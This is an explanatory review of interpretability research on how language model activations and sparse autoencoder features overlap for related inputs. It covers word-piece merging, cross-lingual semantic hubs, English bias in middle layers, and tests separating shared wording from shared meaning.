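# Why related inputs share internal features in larger language models, and how nearest neighbours are used to read them

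## Activations, features and what it means for two inputs to overlap

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word in a text is. It processes the text through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces lists of numbers that represent the text. Texts with related content tend to produce similar lists, sometimes even when they share almost no words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, measure how much the lists for two texts overlap. To interpret a list they don't understand, they also look for similar lists whose source texts they know.

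### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model then replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, from a table learned in training. A vector in a large model has several thousand entries. It represents a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or equivalently an arrow with a length and a direction.

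Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer changes these vectors by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of one layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between tokens, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the same sentence. In most chat models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so some studies use the last token's vector to represent a whole text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It takes many weighted sums of the vector's entries, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and combines the results into another vector, which is added to the token's existing one. A common choice of function is ReLU, which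 leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers call the vector for one token after one layer an activation, or hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a model with 62 layers has 620 activations.

The next layer responds similarly to similar activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, describes the weights of a single unit as a template, and the unit fires more strongly the better the incoming vector matches it. The dot product measures this match by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For any two activations, the dot products with the same weights differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the activations, so nearby activations give similar results, and ReLU never widens the difference between them. Attention starts from weighted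 sums too. Most transformers also rescale activations before each block, so a vector's direction matters more than its length.

Similar activations are not interchangeable. A unit whose weights point along the direction in which two activations differ will respond differently to each, even if they match in every other direction.

The idea of representing similar meanings with nearby vectors is much older than transformers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in 1954 that words in similar contexts have related meanings, and to J. R. Firth's 1957 slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, found that Harris's theory stays within linguistic form, while Firth's also includes the cultural situation. The psychologist Charles Osgood used people's ratings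 to place meanings in a geometric space. Latent semantic analysis, which emerged in the late 1980s, derived vectors from text alone and could give similar vectors to words that never occurred together. Methods of this kind gave each word one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a lender or the side of a river. ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), computed each token's vector from the entire sentence around it. A transformer's activations also depend on context.

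### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is a single hidden unit of an MLP, and its value is a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function. Some neurons respond to only one thing, but Elhage and colleagues describe many that respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. These neurons, which they call polysemantic, make it harder to read a model neuron by neuron. The residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, has no neurons in this sense. No operation there singles out individual entries, so a property of the text may be represented along any direction.

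Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input, such as being about finance or being in French. On this view an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if raising or lowering its strength also shifts the model's behaviour in the matching way. They regard the sum of directions as a useful approximation, because some properties need curved or many-dimensional structures that no single direction captures.

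A thousand-dimensional space contains at most a thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Using them causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the other active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only while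 features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom active together.

Mixed neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, two features at right angles will both show up in both neurons if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. How far superposition occurs in trained language models is disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the mixed neurons of an early image model to faults of architecture and weak tools, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative firing separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model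 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features meant to replace them. Neurons may yet return as the standard unit for comparing inputs, but most of the relevant studies currently compare whole activations or learned features.

### Sparse autoencoders

Feature directions do not come with a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find them, by having it rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of that year. Their SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

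fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here x is the activation and F is the number of features in the dictionary. For each feature i, the encoder takes the dot product of x with a learned template eᵢ, adds a learned offset cᵢ, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A feature is active if its result is above zero, and fᵢ(x) is its strength. To compute the reconstructed activation x̂, the decoder starts from a fixed vector b and adds each active feature's decoder vector dᵢ multiplied by its strength.

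Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + … + f_F(x)|d_F|)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term penalizes the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Barez and colleagues describe later designs that obtain sparsity in other ways. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when it falls below that threshold.

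The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Comparing active features could therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, which comparing whole activations would include. The dictionary entries are also only estimates of whatever the model itself uses. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) therefore use a separate word, "latent", for an SAE's learned direction.

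### Two ways to measure overlap

Cosine similarity compares two vectors x and y as wholes. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Strong features contribute far more to it than weak ones.

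Intersection over union, also called Jaccard overlap, ignores strength. If F(s) is the set of features active for text s, then

IoU(s, t) = |F(s) ∩ F(t)| / |F(s) ∪ F(t)|

which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. It runs from 0 to 1. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, applies it to the SAE features active at the last token of each text, and a feature that barely clears its threshold adds as much to the score as the strongest one.

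An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that three sentences activate the following features, with all feature directions at right angles:

| Feature | A: "The bank approved the loan" | B: "The lender granted the credit" | C: "They walked along the river bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "bank" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the word "lender" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| finance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| approval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
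| river | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| walking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B share two features, finance and approval, out of the four active in either, so their intersection over union is 2/4, or 0.5. A and C share only the feature for the word "bank", one out of five, which gives 0.2. By this measure, A and B, the two sentences about lending, are the closer pair.

Each vector has length √(9 + 1 + 1) = √11, so the denominator of the cosine is 11 for every pair. The dot product of A and B is 1 + 1 = 2, and the cosine is 0.18. The dot product of A and C is 3 × 3 = 9, and the cosine is 0.82. The two sentences containing "bank" are now far closer, although the sentences and their features have not changed.

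The reversal comes from differences in feature strength. If every active feature had strength 1, the cosines would be 0.67 for A and B and 0.33 for A and C, the same order as intersection over union. If the original strengths are kept but only features with strength above 2 count as active, A and C overlap completely and A and B do not overlap at all. An SAE's threshold can therefore determine the ranking regardless of which formula is used.

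The measured overlap also depends on the SAE's dictionary. A larger SAE might have no general finance feature, only one for bank lending that is active in A and another for consumer credit that is active in B. A and B would then share one feature out of five, giving an intersection over union of 0.2, no higher than for A and C. The example also assumed that feature directions are at right angles. If the directions for "bank" and "lender" were 60 degrees apart, the cosine of A and B would rise from 0.18 to 0.59, but their intersection over union would stay at 0.5 because "bank" and "lender" would still be separate dictionary entries.

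Neither score determines how a later layer uses the sentences. A unit with weights along the finance direction responds equally to A and B and not at all to C, even though A is closer to C than to B by cosine similarity.

Bolik and colleagues found that the two measures gave related but different word rankings in Gemma 3 270M, a very small open model from Google. They put single words into a fixed sentence frame and ranked them by how similar they were to the name of their category. For words of several tokens, they averaged the activations before taking the cosine and pooled the active features before taking intersection over union.

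A raw score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the much larger Gemma-3-27B, Karne measured a mean intersection over union of 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones, and 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases. The SAEs in that study had only 10 to 20 features active at a time, so single scores are coarse. For two texts with 15 active features each, a seventh shared feature raises the score from 0.25 to 0.30.

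The same pair of texts can thus look alike or unlike even though the model hasn't changed. In trained models, does the overlap reflect shared meaning, shared wording or the way researchers count it? And what can researchers learn from it when they have only an activation, the features active in it and a store of other activations to compare it with?

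## How representations change from words to meanings through the layers

How much the activations for two texts overlap depends on the layer. In the first few layers, activations mostly reflect the particular tokens in each text. Towards the middle of the network, texts with the same meaning have more similar activations, even when the languages differ. In the last layers, activations increasingly reflect the words the model is about to produce. Studies of many models support this outline, but their findings differ on whether the middle-layer representations are neutral between languages or closer to English.

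### Joining word pieces

Many word pieces mean little on their own. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as two pieces, "Libert" and "arian". Earlier researchers had found neurons in that model that responded to the whole word, so some layer must have joined the pieces.

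Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this step in Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. They took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially. They scored each split by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the activation at the split word's last piece and the activation for the whole word. In the top fifth of words by this score, the split version led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time, against 24% in the bottom fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" preserved the word, but splitting it into "advance" and "d" produced continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

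To find the parts responsible, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The split "po" + "or" gives a good match for "poor", while "err" + "or" gives a bad match for "error". Both end in the same token, so the difference must come from the earlier piece, and only attention can carry that information to the last token. In pairs like this, copying the second layer's attention output from the good run into the bad one closed 53% of the gap towards the good run's word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

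The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which marks word order in a way that lets attention use relative positions, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

How the MLP produces the word is less certain. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes word representations as being pulled from the MLP layers, like entries from a dictionary. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output up from zero and saw the match improve smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, which they take as evidence against a lookup. This is not conclusive, because a stored vector scaled in the same way could also give a smooth curve. Their method also excludes the rare words and names that tokenizers actually split, since these have no whole-word activation to compare with.

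### Matching meanings across languages and data types

After a model has identified the words in its inputs, it can start to represent similar meanings in similar ways. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever their language or type of data. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that a region of the temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and other sources.

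Their main test used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They ran these through four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2 and Llama-3 had learned mostly from English and Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, while BLOOM had a more even mixture. At each layer they compared the activations at the last token. Because cosine similarities were high in general, they subtracted a baseline:

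score = cos(sentence, its translation) − average cosine of non-matching pairs

The score was above zero and highest in the middle layers, including in BLOOM.

Arithmetic, images and sound gave similar results. The activation for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three", which could be simply because the digits and the number words mean the same thing. But it was also closer to the activation for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. In models trained on pictures or sound as well as text, the activations for images were closer to those for their own captions than to those for mismatched captions, and the same was true of sounds and their labels.

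Shared words could also explain some of these matches. Wu and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and a logical notation for their meaning, which contains the same names. Swapping the two names in the notation makes it wrong without changing its vocabulary. The sentence's representation was still closer to the correct notation's than to the swapped version's, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

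The logit lens is a way to examine what a model's middle layers represent. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation and gives the tokens that would be most likely if the network ended there. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages of Chinese from Wikipedia, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation was more likely than chance in the early layers. After layer 17, the English token was clearly more likely than the Chinese one, and it remained so until layer 31. When Baichuan-2 processed English, the Chinese tokens were more likely in the middle layers. In BLOOM, the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, so a model can match translations without passing through a form that is recognisable as any language.

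Later layers use this shared form. Wu and colleagues took the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama-3's activations as the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the text's sentiment about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did. In sums such as "4=1+3", they used English number words to lower the next number by one. At the strongest settings, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90% of cases, adding a term to make up the difference.

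### Separating meaning from sentence structure

Sentences can resemble each other in grammar as well as in meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured these two kinds of similarity separately in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They paired each of about 2,000 short English sentences with a paraphrase and a "syntax twin", an unrelated sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the paraphrase was "The rules must be followed with care" and one twin was "We can barely see the stars".

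Their similarity score compares the nearest neighbours of the original sentences with those of their partners, which are either the paraphrases or the twins. For each original, they found the nearest other original and checked how near the two sentences' partners were to each other. They then repeated the check from partners to originals. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the arrangements of originals and partners are unrelated.

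Syntactic similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer when a sentence was represented by its last few activations in order. Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging a sentence's activations, which discards word order, lowered syntactic similarity and raised semantic similarity.

Acevedo and colleagues then removed each component. For grammar, they averaged the activations of all the twins with a given sequence of parts of speech. For meaning, they averaged the activations of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. If c is such an average, or centroid, and x is the activation of the English sentence, the operation is

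x′ = x − ((x · c) / |c|²) c

which leaves x′ at a right angle to c. Removing the meaning centroid sharply reduced the similarity of English paraphrases, mostly in the central layers, although no English sentence had gone into that centroid. Part of what English paraphrases share in the middle of the network must therefore also be present in other languages. The same removal barely affected syntactic similarity.

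Removing the grammar centroid lowered syntactic similarity and, less strongly, paraphrase similarity. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that grammar is easier to isolate from meaning than meaning is from grammar. A further test complicates this conclusion:

| Centroid removed | Accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech | Correct paraphrase among the three nearest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 85% |
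| meaning | 85% | 66% |
| grammar | 10% | 90% |

At the best layer for each test, removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find, so the asymmetry may depend on the measure. The two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations in the central layers. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave broadly the same results, although in Gemma paraphrase similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

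### Changing the mixture of training languages

Wu and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in much more than their languages. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own. Four had 12 layers and about 177 million parameters, and four had 4 layers and 68 million parameters. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They also trained another 12-layer model without any English.

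They trained cross-layer transcoders on these models to find features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLPs add to the activations instead of reconstructing the activations. In the cross-layer version, a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Its features describe only what the MLPs do, so the method reveals less about attention.

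For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text samples in each language on which it was active. If p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of that total, the feature's multilingual score is their entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in French scores 0, and one that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low at first, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The curve had this shape at every proportion of English and in the model without English, where it peaked around layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta, showed it too. The 4-layer models did not, which suggests that the separation into stages requires a certain depth.

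In the last layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. Setting these to zero and adding another language's features made words in the second language much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments. The late layers therefore appear to combine content shared across languages with a separate signal for the output language.

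The early layers also affected performance. The tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them.

Harrasse and colleagues call the sharing of features in the middle layers an architectural property. Small models of one basic design can't establish that, but their result without English does show that the sharing doesn't require English. The training mixture still had an effect, as the overlap between English features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84% when the proportion of English rose.

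### A peak in intrinsic dimension

The middle layers also stand out in measurements of intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent quantities needed to specify where each one lies, even if the set is curved. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

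Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, estimated this number at each layer of six text models from the older OPT and Pythia families, using 10,000 random 20-word passages. It tended to peak in the middle layers. Simple classifiers recovered semantic properties of a text best near the peak, while their accuracy on surface properties declined through the layers.

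The study also used brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. Three people each spent about 20 hours in an fMRI scanner, and nine listened for 30 minutes with electrodes on the surface of the brain. A linear map from a layer's activations predicted the recorded responses best for layers 40 to 70% of the way through the text models, although the final layers are the best at predicting the next word. Across these models and three speech models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain responses was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes.

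High dimension alone does not produce this success. Cheng and colleagues built random features with an even higher intrinsic dimension, but the correlation between predictions from these features and the fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1. The peak in dimension is better understood as a sign that the model has computed many properties by that stage, and it does not show which ones.

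### Whether the shared form leans towards English

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, summarize two views of the middle layers. The first is that a model trained mostly on English converts other languages into English, solves the task and converts the result back. The second is that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie near English words only because English dominated the training text.

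The strongest recent evidence for an English default comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, copying from a run translating into English switched most outputs to English, starting at about layer 16. An activation from a different sentence worked just as well, so at that layer the activation carried the language and not the content.

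Content followed one layer later. In a reading test, the model's accuracy on questions it usually got wrong in the weaker language rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17 when the copied activation came from the same question in a stronger language. With activations from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Switching to languages other than English mostly became possible only around layers 22 to 24, and even then it often failed. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order of changes at different depths.

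The English signal came from runs whose prompts asked for English, so the case for English as a default depends on how much earlier and more reliably it could be switched on than other languages. The signal is also hard to see by counting features. Copying whole activations put 76 to 97% of outputs into English, while adding or removing the relevant sparse autoencoder features left the share at its original 0 to 5%.

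Martins and Dunn's results seem to contradict both views, because the original language was still detectable in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, they averaged the activations of parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences from the European Parliament, separately for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closer to their own language's average than to either of the others. A classifier could also tell 200 languages apart at every layer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88 to 0.91.

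An invented example shows how activations can cluster by language and still match translations. Suppose that each activation has a language component of strength 3 and a meaning component of strength 1, and that the components for different languages and meanings are all at right angles. An English sentence then has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an unrelated English sentence, 0.1 with its Chinese translation and 0 with an unrelated Chinese sentence. The sentences cluster by language, as in Martins and Dunn's test. The English sentence is still closer to its translation than to the unrelated Chinese sentence, which is all that the comparison by Wu and colleagues requires.

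How strongly a model's middle layers appear to favour English also depends on the test used. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied two kinds of test to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was the logit lens, and the other fitted a distribution to each language's activations and calculated which distribution a new activation most probably came from. The logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the fitted distributions more often favoured the languages of the task. The results differed widely in Llama-3.1 and less in Apertus, a more multilingual model. Because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, Bayazit and colleagues could not say which test was right.

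Even with the logit lens, the leading language is not always English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model was given English recordings and prompts, its middle-layer readings were 52.6% English and 38.5% Chinese. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model adapted to Japanese showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on. For grammar, the amount of training text may matter even less. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that grammatical mechanisms transferred best to and from the languages with the most typical grammars, not those with the most data.

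The evidence so far favours the view that models use a shared but biased form for meanings across languages, rather than literally translating into English. BLOOM and the model without English both match meanings across languages, and Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models that had also learned a second language. The second language changed the relative positions of English concepts by more than the usual variation between training runs, and on average the change was largest in the middle layers.

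## Shared wording against shared meaning: what controlled tests find

Paraphrases usually share words as well as meaning, so either could explain why two of them produce similar activations. Comparing them with random pairs does not show which, because random pairs differ in both. Acevedo and colleagues kept only paraphrases whose word overlap with the original was below 0.65, but that limit still allows many shared words.

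Suppose a similarity score is the sum of a baseline, an amount w for shared wording and an amount m for shared meaning. If paraphrases score 0.3 more than random pairs, then w + m = 0.3, and any split between the two fits the result. Finding w and m separately requires pairs that share only wording or only meaning.

### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, built such pairs from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have labelled the senses of the words. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and formed four kinds of sentence pair:

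| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

In each sentence, they recorded the values of the MLP neurons at the last token of the target word, using nine models from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. On average, cosine similarity was highest for pairs that shared both word and sense, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the sense, and unrelated pairs. Intersection over union gave the same order.

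To express the difference as one number, Ait Hou and Hwa defined the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S_word − S_sense) / (S_both − S_neither)

Each S is the average similarity of pairs that share what its subscript names. If the contributions of wording (w) and meaning (m) add up, the numerator is w − m and the denominator is w + m. R is then 0 when the two contribute equally, 1 when meaning contributes nothing, and negative when meaning contributes more than wording. The share due to wording is (1 + R)/2, not R itself.

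In LLaMA-2-70B, the average over all layers was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the sense, and R was 0.45. If the ratio comes from these same averages, the total range from unrelated pairs to fully matching ones is

(0.117 − 0.076) / 0.45 ≈ 0.091

Solving gives w ≈ 0.066 for wording and m ≈ 0.025 for meaning, so wording accounts for about 73% of the range. Even pairs that use the same word in the same sense would score only about 0.14, so most of what the neurons represent at that point comes from elsewhere in the sentence.

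The split assumes that the contributions of wording and meaning add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from this of less than 0.04 in every model and called them small, but 0.04 is large compared with a range of 0.091. Departures of up to that size would put wording's share between 66% and 90%, which is still more than meaning's.

### How much the layers change the balance

In GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R is almost bound to start high, because two uses of "bank" enter the first layer as the same vector. It starts below 1 only because synonyms already have more similar vectors than unrelated words do.

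Ait Hou and Hwa measured R on these raw vectors too, and found values between about 0.71 and 0.89 in eight models. In the models that read from left to right, R rose slightly in the first layer, for example from 0.71 to 0.74 in GPT-2. They take this as evidence that the models amplify the effect of wording rather than just inherit it. That holds for the first layer, but by the later layers R had fallen far below its input value, to 0.29 in Pythia-12B and 0.25 in LLaMA-2-13B, so the processing as a whole reduces the weight of wording relative to meaning.

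Measuring at the target word also favours wording, because the model has just received the token that the same-word pairs share. Seven of the nine models read only from left to right, so in "The bank was muddy" they process "bank" before they reach any word that settles its sense. Measuring at "muddy" or at the end of the sentence could give a different balance. Missing context cannot be the whole explanation, however. BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, had low values of 0.21 and 0.25, but LLaMA-2-13B, which reads only from left to right, also had a low value.

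The comparison is also uneven because two uses of "bank" match exactly in form, while synonyms match only roughly in meaning, which lowers the score for shared meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the texts, but the two senses of these words differed about as much as those of the other words.

The result does not depend on SemCor's texts, which date from the 1960s. The effect of wording was stronger with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, where GPT-2's ratio fell only from 0.98 to 0.57. The models' age is harder to rule out as a factor, since the newest, LLaMA-2, came out in 2023.

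### Features that ignore the sense of a word

Sparse autoencoders do not remove the effect of wording. Ait Hou and Hwa called a feature sense-blind if it was active for both senses of a word and its average strength differed between them by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32% of the features active for a word were sense-blind in GPT-2, and 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M. Enlarging the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features made little difference; in the middle of GPT-2, the share went from 24% to 26%.

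These percentages are rough because, with about ten sentences for each sense, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, as much as the threshold. A feature can also be blind to sense without representing a word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a GPT-2 feature that was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". They conclude that it encodes word form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so its activity can't be used to distinguish one word from another. It more likely represents something very general.

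The evidence from neurons is clearer. In most models, fewer than 1% of neurons had values that differed by more than two standard deviations between the senses of a word. A simple classifier using these sense-selective neurons identified the sense 91% of the time in GPT-2, compared with 69% using randomly chosen neurons and 42%, which is near chance, using neurons insensitive to sense. With any of the three groups, the classifier identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Replacing the sense-selective neurons' values with their averages lowered GPT-2's accuracy at continuing a sentence in the right sense by 8 percentage points from 73%. Doing the same to the insensitive neurons lowered it by less than 1 point. Meaning can therefore contribute little to a similarity score and still affect what the model writes.

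Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for the effect of wording in a small set of directions. For 62 words they subtracted the average activation of a synonym from the average activation of the word, which leaves mostly the difference in form. They then found the main directions along which these differences vary and removed them from the activations:

| Directions removed | GPT-2: S_word − S_sense | GPT-2: R | Pythia-1B: S_word − S_sense | Pythia-1B: R |
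|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, cut R by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The gap itself shrank more, by 61% and 66%. Removing 50 directions made pairs that shared a sense more similar than pairs that shared a word.

The reversal is partly to be expected, because the differences for 62 words span at most 62 directions, and removing 50 of them erases most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms. A stronger test would use words that played no part in finding the directions. The paper's account of the change is also inconsistent with its published gaps. It describes same-word similarity as rising and same-sense similarity as dropping, which would widen the gap, but the published gaps fit only the opposite pattern.

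Some evidence suggests that the directions are not specific to the chosen synonyms. When Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the synonyms with the nearest words in GPT-2's input embedding table, the new directions overlapped with the originals by 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random directions.

### Paraphrases against misleading sentences

Testing whole sentences avoids the dependence on a single token. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used triplets of an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" with "outside".

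Counting distinct words, the anchor shares six of eight with the distractor and only three of nine with the paraphrase. A score based on vocabulary alone would therefore choose the distractor. A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair of the three:

success rate = share of triplets with D(a, p) < min(D(a, q), D(p, q))

a is the anchor, p the paraphrase and q the distractor. D is the distance between two activations x and y, each scaled to length 1. Its square is 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so the closest pair is also the pair with the highest cosine similarity. If the three distances fell in random order, the success rate would be one third.

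Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 triplets from SugarCrepe++, a set of picture captions, and 125,000 from CounterFact, a set of factual prompts. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 before and after each was trained to follow instructions. They also tested two embedding models, which developers train, mainly for search, to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 had failures at every depth, but separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers. Averaging the activations of all tokens generally worked better than using the last token. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the network but raised success in the second half. Many caption triplets still failed in the upper layers.

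The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and did poorly when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Training for similarity of meaning therefore reduces the influence of wording but does not remove it.

The two sets of triplets differ in difficulty. In the CounterFact example that Rizwan and colleagues give, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor and the distractor shares only two. Matching vocabulary would therefore give the right answer, so success on such items is weak evidence of sensitivity to meaning.

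The caption distractors have the opposite problem, because they share most of the anchor's meaning as well as its words. A motorcycle outside a building is still a parked motorcycle near a building, so a representation of the general scene could reasonably place the two captions close together. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for "A motorcycle is parked" are identical in both sentences at every layer, because the difference comes later, and both averages include them. A failure on such a triplet shows that the layer gives little weight to one changed detail, but not that it represents words instead of meanings.

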